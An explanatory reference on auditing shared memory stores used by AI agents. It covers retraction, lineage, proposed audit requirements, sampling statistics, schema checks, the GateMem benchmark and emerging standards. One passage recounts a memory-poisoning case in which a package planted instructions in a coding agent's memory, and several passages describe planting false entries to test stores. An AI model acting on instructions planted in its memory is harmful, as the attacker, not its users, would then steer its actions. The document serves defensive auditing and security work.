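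Wikipedia has the same problem, although anyone can correct its articles. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes an analysis of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction, and a fifth afterwards without warning readers. Just over a quarter of the citations included a note about the retraction.

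If a shared store records which agents use each entry, its software can alert those agents' owners when an entry is retracted and open a review of each entry derived from it. Journals can't warn readers this way because they have no list of them.

### Marking and deleting

Keeping a false entry with a warning is safer than deleting it. If the store deletes the entry, the next agent that makes the same mistake will submit it as new, and nothing will show that someone has already disproved it. This is why Wikidata's editors leave known errors visible with a deprecated rank. Deletion also breaks the lineage, so nobody can trace what agents derived from the entry. Anyone who kept a copy and looks up the entry will find nothing, and so will have no reason to doubt it.

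A retraction mark should make it easy to tell which version is correct, and a clear mark can work well for language models. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law. Without labels, they picked the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as chance. When each version carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models picked the right one 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, reached only 65%.

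Ordinary searches should return the replacement or a short retraction notice, and show the old text only on request. A mark at the bottom of the old page would not have the same effect. The notice should state the reason, the date and the evidence, and it has to replace every known copy of the retracted entry.

Some content must be deleted, even from raw logs that otherwise stay unaltered. An entry may contain personal data that someone has a right to have erased, a password, or instructions that are dangerous for anyone to read. It may also contain a hostile command that can harm an agent that opens the entry only to investigate.

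Deleting the entry alone is not enough, because its content may remain in summaries and copies. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent memory* lists deletion after an item has been "summarized, indexed, or shared elsewhere" among the decisions a production system has to make. The software should use the lineage records to find the affected summaries and copies, erase the content from all of them, and rebuild the summaries from what remains. It can leave a stub with an identifier, a date and a general reason such as "privacy", as long as the stub reveals nothing about the content. Owners should also check backups, because restoring one later could bring the entry back.

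### Narrowing the test lesson

Suppose a store with no admission gate had accepted "Always run tests serially", and agents had used it in three places. The results for parallel runs are now:

| | 2 cores | 16 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 4.1 | Deadlocked | Not tried |
| Driver 5.0 | Passed | Passed |

The maintainers narrow the entry rather than retract it, because a check of the database's locks has confirmed the deadlock. Calling it outdated would also be wrong, since it was never true for every machine. An agent uses the logs to write a new entry limited to driver 4.1, two cores and a real database. The old entry stays on record, marked "too broad", with a link to the new one.

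The software then compares everything derived from the old entry with the new conditions.

| Derived from the old entry | Where it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The first team's setting of one worker | Driver 4.1, two cores | Keep it |
| The second team's setting of one worker | Driver 5.0, sixteen cores | Withdraw it and try parallel tests on a copy of the database |
| A template that sets one worker for all new projects | Any machine | Limit the setting to driver 4.1 with two cores |

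The second team's trial passes, and the team gets back half an hour per run. Fixing the template matters most, because the uncorrected template would have passed the old advice to projects whose agents had never read the entry.

When the first team upgrades to driver 5.0, its agent supersedes the entry "This repository uses driver 4.1" and records the date. That change prompts a review of the team's one-worker setting. The lesson about driver 4.1 needs no edit, and teams that still use that driver can keep relying on it.

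## Testing whether a shared store meets the standard

A store's owners can promise to trace sources, state conditions and retract errors without doing any of it reliably. Outsiders can check these promises only if each one becomes a requirement that a store can pass or fail. The eight requirements below are this reference's proposal, and no standards body has adopted them. The sample sizes and pass marks are suggestions.

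### A complete record

An auditor needs full records to inspect. This is the one for the test lesson on 10 August 2026, with invented identifiers and dates.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | L-0417 |
| Claim | Most parallel runs of the integration tests deadlock |
| Advice | Run the tests one at a time |
| Earlier wording | "Always run tests serially", returned on 4 May because it had no conditions |
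| Writer | Agent A-12, model build 2026-04-18, for the first team |
| Time | Observed and first written up on 4 May 2026 |
| Method | Deadlocks: observed. "Most": inferred from the runs |
| Evidence | Logs R1 (deadlock) and R2 (serial run passed), 4 May; R3, 20 May, and R4, 2 June (deadlocks on other teams); R5, 12 June (direct look at the locks); R6, 3 July (deadlock on a new team) |
| Parent entries | None |
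| Entries the writer had read | None |
| Conditions believed to matter | Driver 4.1; two cores; real database |
| Conditions merely present | Ubuntu 24.04 in every run |
| Visibility | All agents with access to the store |
| Test results | Four passes, no failures. R3, R4 and R6 share the driver's deadlock message; R5 does not rely on it |
| Uses that tested nothing | Five serial runs |
| Confidence | 71%, moderate |
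| Last test and next test | 3 July 2026; due again by 3 October |
| Review | Reviewer P-3 approved it for all agents on 12 June, after the lock check |
| Status | Active; no replacement; no retraction |
| Derived entries | One-worker setting in the project template, limited to driver 4.1 with two cores |
| Related entries | Parallel runs passed on driver 5.0, with two cores and with sixteen |

R1 does not count as a test of the lesson because the lesson was drawn from it. Confidence stayed at 71% after R6 because R6 was the third report to rely on the same driver message.

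### Eight requirements

| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage reaches a raw record | Pick random entries and follow their parent links to the end | A chain ends in a missing log, or circles back to the entry |
| Citations support the claim | Show a reviewer the claim and its evidence, without the stated confidence | The evidence is irrelevant or supports only a weaker claim |
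| Scope conditions can be evaluated | Run each entry's check on a machine that fits, one that does not, and one that hides a needed value | The answers are not "met", "violated" and "unknown", in that order |
| Stated confidence matches outcomes | Run new tests on 50 random entries from each grade | The share that holds up is clearly outside the grade's range |
| Planted copies do not raise confidence | Submit one report five times, reworded, from five accounts | Confidence rises after the first report |
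| The store catches planted falsehoods in time | Plant 30 false entries and wait for the deadline that the owners set in advance | A false entry is still active at the deadline |
| Retraction reaches derived entries | Retract a planted entry that has summaries, copies and further entries built on it | A descendant stays active without review, or an agent can fetch the old text without a warning |
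| Agents do better with the store than without it | Give the same agent unseen tasks, with and without the store | No clear gain, or a loss in one family of tasks |

Three of these tests need a control, because a useless store could pass them. A store that ignores all reports would pass the copy test, so the auditor should also submit an independent test result and see whether confidence rises. A store that rejects everything would catch every planted falsehood, so the auditor should plant true entries alongside the false ones. In the retraction test, at least one descendant should have other support and should survive.

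Planted falsehoods could mislead real users, so the auditor should work on a copy of the store with test agents. The planted entries should be mixed into the reviewers' normal queue. Some should arrive through ordinary routes, such as a document that an agent reads during a task, because an attacker would use those too.

In the last requirement, "unseen" means that none of the store's logs came from the test tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 200 unseen tasks twice, once with the store and once without. With the store, it succeeds at 24 tasks that it fails without it, and fails 10 that it otherwise completes. The net gain is 14 tasks, or 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13 points. The store passes, but someone should find out which entries caused the 10 failures. The test needs repeating as the store grows, because the memories in Zhang and colleagues' experiments often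 helped at first and did harm later.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose a share p of a store's entries is faulty. The chance that n random entries contain no faults is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a store's entries are faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 300 random entries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At higher fault rates, the chance is even smaller. An auditor who checks 300 random entries and finds no faults can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no faults, dividing 3 by the number of entries checked gives the approximate upper limit.

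| Random entries checked, no faults found | Fault rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% fault rate could still mean 100 faulty entries in a store of 10,000. The limit also covers only faults the auditor can recognise. If the auditor overlooks one fault in five, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1.2%.

The auditor has to fix the sample size before starting, because adding entries until the result looks acceptable would make the stated 95% confidence level wrong. One fault in 300 entries raises the upper limit on the fault rate to about 1.6%, so an auditor who wants to allow for one fault and still show a rate below 1% should plan for about 475 entries.

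An auditor who samples all entries with equal probability can estimate what share of the store is faulty. That can differ greatly from the share of reads that return a faulty entry, which the auditor has to estimate by sampling from the log of reads.

Suppose 100 popular entries in a store of 10,000 get 5,000 reads a month each, and the other 9,900 get 50 each. If ten of the popular entries are the only faulty ones, 0.1% of entries are faulty, but about 5% of reads return a faulty entry. An audit of 300 entries picked at random would miss all ten about three times out of four, whereas a random sample of 300 reads would include about 15 that returned a faulty entry.

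Sampling only by reads has the opposite weakness. It would rarely reach an entry about a certificate that a team renews once a year, or a hostile entry that nobody has retrieved yet, so a large store needs both samples.

### An audit that finds faults

An auditor checks 300 random entries from a store of 10,000 and finds 12 with faults:

- Five cite logs that no longer exist.
- Four cite evidence that supports only a weaker claim.
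- Two have "always" as their only condition.
- One is false.

The estimated fault rate is 12/300, or 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%. If the standard allows a fault rate of at most 1%, the store clearly fails.

Correcting the 12 entries would leave nearly 400 others with faults, so the owners have to look for causes. Four of the five missing logs came from one team, whose server deletes logs after 30 days. The owners search that team's older entries and find 140 with the same problem. They change the deletion rule and mark those entries as untraceable until someone tests their claims again.

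The auditor also checks the entries behind 300 random reads. Of these, 27 (9%) returned a faulty entry, with an interval of about 6% to 13%. Eighteen of the 27 returned the same project template, so correcting it would lower the estimated share of faulty reads from 9% to 3%, more than any other single repair would.

Once the owners finish, the auditor draws new samples. Rechecking the old ones would show only that the owners had read the audit.

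### What schema checks can catch

The easiest checks cover the form of a record. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a record must have and the values they may hold. A program called a validator compares each record with the schema and lists the violations.

Wikidata's editors attach such rules, called property constraints, to individual properties. One constraint allows only one value for a date of birth, and another calls for a reference. Software reports violations but usually doesn't stop an editor from saving the statement, and editors can list exceptions. Allowing violations suits an open knowledge base because some unusual facts break the rules.

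SHACL, a W3C language from 2017, checks whole graphs of linked data. For the test lesson, a SHACL rule could require a confidence between 0 and 1, a driver condition written as a version number, and a chain of parent links that reaches something labeled as a log. This would catch many gaps in lineage within seconds. But the record would still pass if the writer entered "5.0" when the machine had driver 4.1, or linked to a real but irrelevant log.

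A schema can also leave out the fields that matter most. Mozilla.ai's *Schema*, the documentation for version 0.3.1 of the format used by its cq service, requires only an identifier, a topic tag and an insight stating what happened, why it matters and what to do. The optional context covers programming languages, frameworks and a general pattern. The format has no standard fields for evidence links, parent entries, library versions or core counts. Developers can add such fields as extensions, but these don't carry over to other implementations.

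The scoring rules in *Schema* would probably fail the copy test. A new entry starts with a confidence of 0.5, which rises by 0.1 with each confirmation and falls by 0.15 with each flag, within limits of 0 and 1. The request to confirm an entry contains only the entry's identifier, so an agent can't use it to report what it tested or where. Unless the server adds its own checks, the five uninformative serial runs would raise the confidence of "Always run tests serially" to 1.0. A flag saying that the entry is incorrect would then lower it only to 0.85, and agents that query the store would never see the explanation attached to that flag.

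The March proposal for cq had more of the necessary fields. Wilson's sample record includes the number of contributing organisations, the people who approved each wider release, and a rule that lowers confidence after 90 days without confirmation. None of these is a standard field in version 0.3.1. But even in the proposal, context only affects how entries are ranked and never excludes one, so agents could still receive a lesson whose conditions their machine doesn't meet.

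Publishing a schema does not ensure that anyone applies it. According to *Canonical JSON Schemas and scoring values for cq*, the schema package deliberately includes no validator, so developers who use it must supply their own.

### Testing access, deletion and poisoning

*GateMem* (2026) tests how a system behaves instead of how its records look. It simulates 91 long episodes in medical, office, education and household settings, in which many people write to one memory. At 2,218 points, someone asks a question. The benchmark measures the share of legitimate questions that the system answers properly (U), the share of access tests it fails (A), and the share of deletion tests it fails (F). The overall score is

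U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

Multiplying the three prevents a system from making up for leaks with good recall. A system that refuses every question scores zero.

These are the results for GPT-5.4 in the medical setting:

| Method | Proper answers | Access failures | Deletion failures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% | 44.7 |
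| Retrieval that considers access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8 |
| Mem0, a dedicated memory system | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 25.8 |

Adding access rules to retrieval more than halved the access failures, but the system also lost over 40% of its proper answers. No method did well on all three measures across the settings. Even with the whole history in the prompt, GPT-5.4 failed 33.9% of the access tests in the office setting.

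After a retraction, an auditor should ask agents indirect questions as well as search for the old entry, because systems running on GPT-4o-mini were prone to confirm deleted details when asked yes-or-no questions.

*GateMem* tests only what users can get a system to reveal, so passing doesn't show that the owners have erased anything from databases, indexes or summaries. It also doesn't test whether a store's claims are true, or compare agents with and without memory.

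OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, includes memory and context poisoning (ASI06) in its list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, describes an example that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer copied a repository and approved the installation of a software package. The package placed instructions in the agent's memory and global settings, where they could affect other projects. Anthropic closed that particular route by removing user memories from the system prompt.

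The entry has nine guidelines, including scanning new memories, requiring source attribution, keeping an agent's own output from re-entering trusted memory, running adversarial tests and expiring unverified material. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, the developer Velida quotes the guidelines and applies them to a personal health-tracking app. Velida found that the app never scanned messages before saving them, kept conversations indefinitely and had no adversarial tests.

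The guidelines don't define what counts as passing, so a developer can follow one literally and miss its purpose. Under one guideline, an agent needs two separate factors, such as a provenance score and a human check, before it may use a high-impact memory. In Velida's code sketch for this guideline, a message less than 24 hours old counts as verified, and every new message starts with full trust. A poisoned message would therefore satisfy both factors on the day it arrived, and planting one as a test would immediately expose the problem.

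### Standards work in 2026

Several groups began work on standards for agent memory in 2026, mostly to let memories move between products. A W3C community group adopted a charter on 19 June. W3C's *Version 1.0 Charter Adopted* (2026) lists a portable format, agent identity, sharing that owners can revoke, audit trails that reveal tampering, and erasure. These features would help an auditor tell who wrote an entry and whether anyone altered it later, but an unaltered entry can still be wrong. The work is also at an early stage. W3C reports that the editor for independent submissions at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has released the protocol draft the group relies on from the publication queue.

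Individuals have also submitted drafts to the IETF, but none is an IETF standard. The most detailed is PAMSPEC, which Infantado and Leroux (2026) describe in *Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems*. It requires provenance for every entry and an append-only history of changes. It also separates an entry's validation status from its life-cycle stage, so an active entry can still be unverified. It groups its requirements into profiles that developers can test. For example, an agent that tries to update an outdated version of an entry must get an error instead of overwriting the newer one.

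The evaluation profile would make comparisons with and without a store easier to repeat. It freezes a snapshot of the store and labels everything agents write during the test. An auditor could use such labels to remove planted entries afterwards, as long as reviewers can't see the labels.

The draft also has gaps. Infantado and Leroux define no standard field for the conditions under which a claim holds, and their "Memory Scope" is a boundary for access and policy. The smallest profile, PAMSPEC-Lite, requires the validation states "unverified" and "corroborated" but not "disputed" or "rejected", so a store could conform without any way to mark an entry as false. The draft expressly excludes a "universal truth engine" from its goals.

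*Knowledge Units for Multi-Model Deliberation* (Farley, 2026) describes a process in which several models answer a question separately, criticise one another's answers, and produce a signed record of where they agreed and disagreed. The record stores a digital fingerprint of each source and counts as potentially stale if a source changes. This is a good test for outdated evidence, but the signatures prove only that the models gave those answers, and models often make the same mistakes. Farley calls their consensus "evidence, not proof". The draft was due to expire on 8 October.

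Two other drafts cover narrower problems. *Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents* (Minh, 2026) defines a file format for moving an agent's memories between services. The IETF draft *Memory Projection Records* (2026) describes a signed record of exactly what the software selected for one request to a model. An auditor could use this record to learn which entries an agent had read, but the record cannot repair bad provenance.

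The US standards agency NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's three priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Shared memory is not a separate priority.

The table compares the more developed instruments with the eight requirements. "Partly" means the instrument tests or supports some of the requirement, and "asks" means it recommends the practice but sets no pass mark.

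| Requirement | Wikidata constraints and SHACL | cq's *Schema* | *GateMem* | OWASP's ASI06 | Infantado and Leroux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | Partly | No | No | Asks | Partly |
| Support from citations | No | No | No | No | No |
| Usable conditions | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Accurate confidence | No | No | No | No | No |
| Resistance to copies | No | No | No | Asks | No |
| Catching falsehoods | No | No | No | Asks | No |
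| Reach of retraction | No | No | Partly | Asks | Partly |
| Benefit over no store | No | No | No | No | Partly |

A store could satisfy every instrument in the table and still be full of claims that its evidence doesn't support.

### Objections

An audit that checks only the form of records can make false entries look credible. If the driver reported a deadlock that hadn't happened, the test lesson's record would be just as complete. Owners should therefore never present the share of records that pass a schema check as a measure of accuracy. Auditors should spend most of their time on the four of the eight requirements that compare the store with something outside the record (citation support, confidence, falsehoods and benefit). Even then, an auditor who trusts the same faulty driver could miss the error.

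Owners can also game a published test. An owner whose store has 400 faulty entries among 10,000 can lower its fault rate from 4% to 1% by adding 30,000 trivial but correct facts. The sample of reads would expose this, since agents would hardly ever retrieve the added facts. Owners could also recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them with special care, or tune the gate to last year's planted falsehoods. The auditor should therefore use ordinary-looking accounts, write new falsehoods each time, and report every result instead of one average score. These measures make honest repair easier relative to cheating, though cheating remains possible.

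The strongest practical objection to the audit is the time it takes. At ten minutes per check, the two samples of 300 take 100 hours. Suppose a faulty read wastes five minutes on average, and the audit leads to repairs that lower the share of faulty reads from 9% to 3%. A team with 20,000 reads a month would recover the 100 hours in the first month and save as much every month after that. A team with 200 reads a month would save one hour a month and need more than eight years to recover the time. That team needs a much smaller set of checks, and if its agents do no better with the store than without it, the easiest remedy is to switch the store off.

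### A small set and a full one

| | Small team | Public store |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Claim, writer, log link, conditions, last test, status and derived entries | Every field in the complete record |
| Audit | The ten most-read entries, once a month | 300 random entries and 300 random reads each quarter, by an outsider |
| Confidence | "Tested" or "untested" | Four grades, with 50 new tests for each |
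| Copies and falsehoods | A person reads each entry before the team can | Planted each month, with controls |
| Retraction | A person works through the list of derived entries | Automatic, with a planted chain each quarter |
| Benefit | 30 tasks with and without the store, twice a year | At least 200 tasks, repeated whenever the main model changes |
| Results | Shared with the team | Published, including failures |

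The small team's monthly audit takes less than two hours. Thirty tasks are enough to detect only a large benefit or loss, but the team can read every failure and see whether an entry caused it. If time runs short, the log link and the conditions should be the last fields the team drops. It can work out grades and count independent reports later from good logs, but it can't recover a driver version that no agent recorded.

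A store should pass the full set of tests before its team opens it to the public. The team's own audits covered readers who had similar machines and a shared interest in honest entries, and the new readers may have neither.
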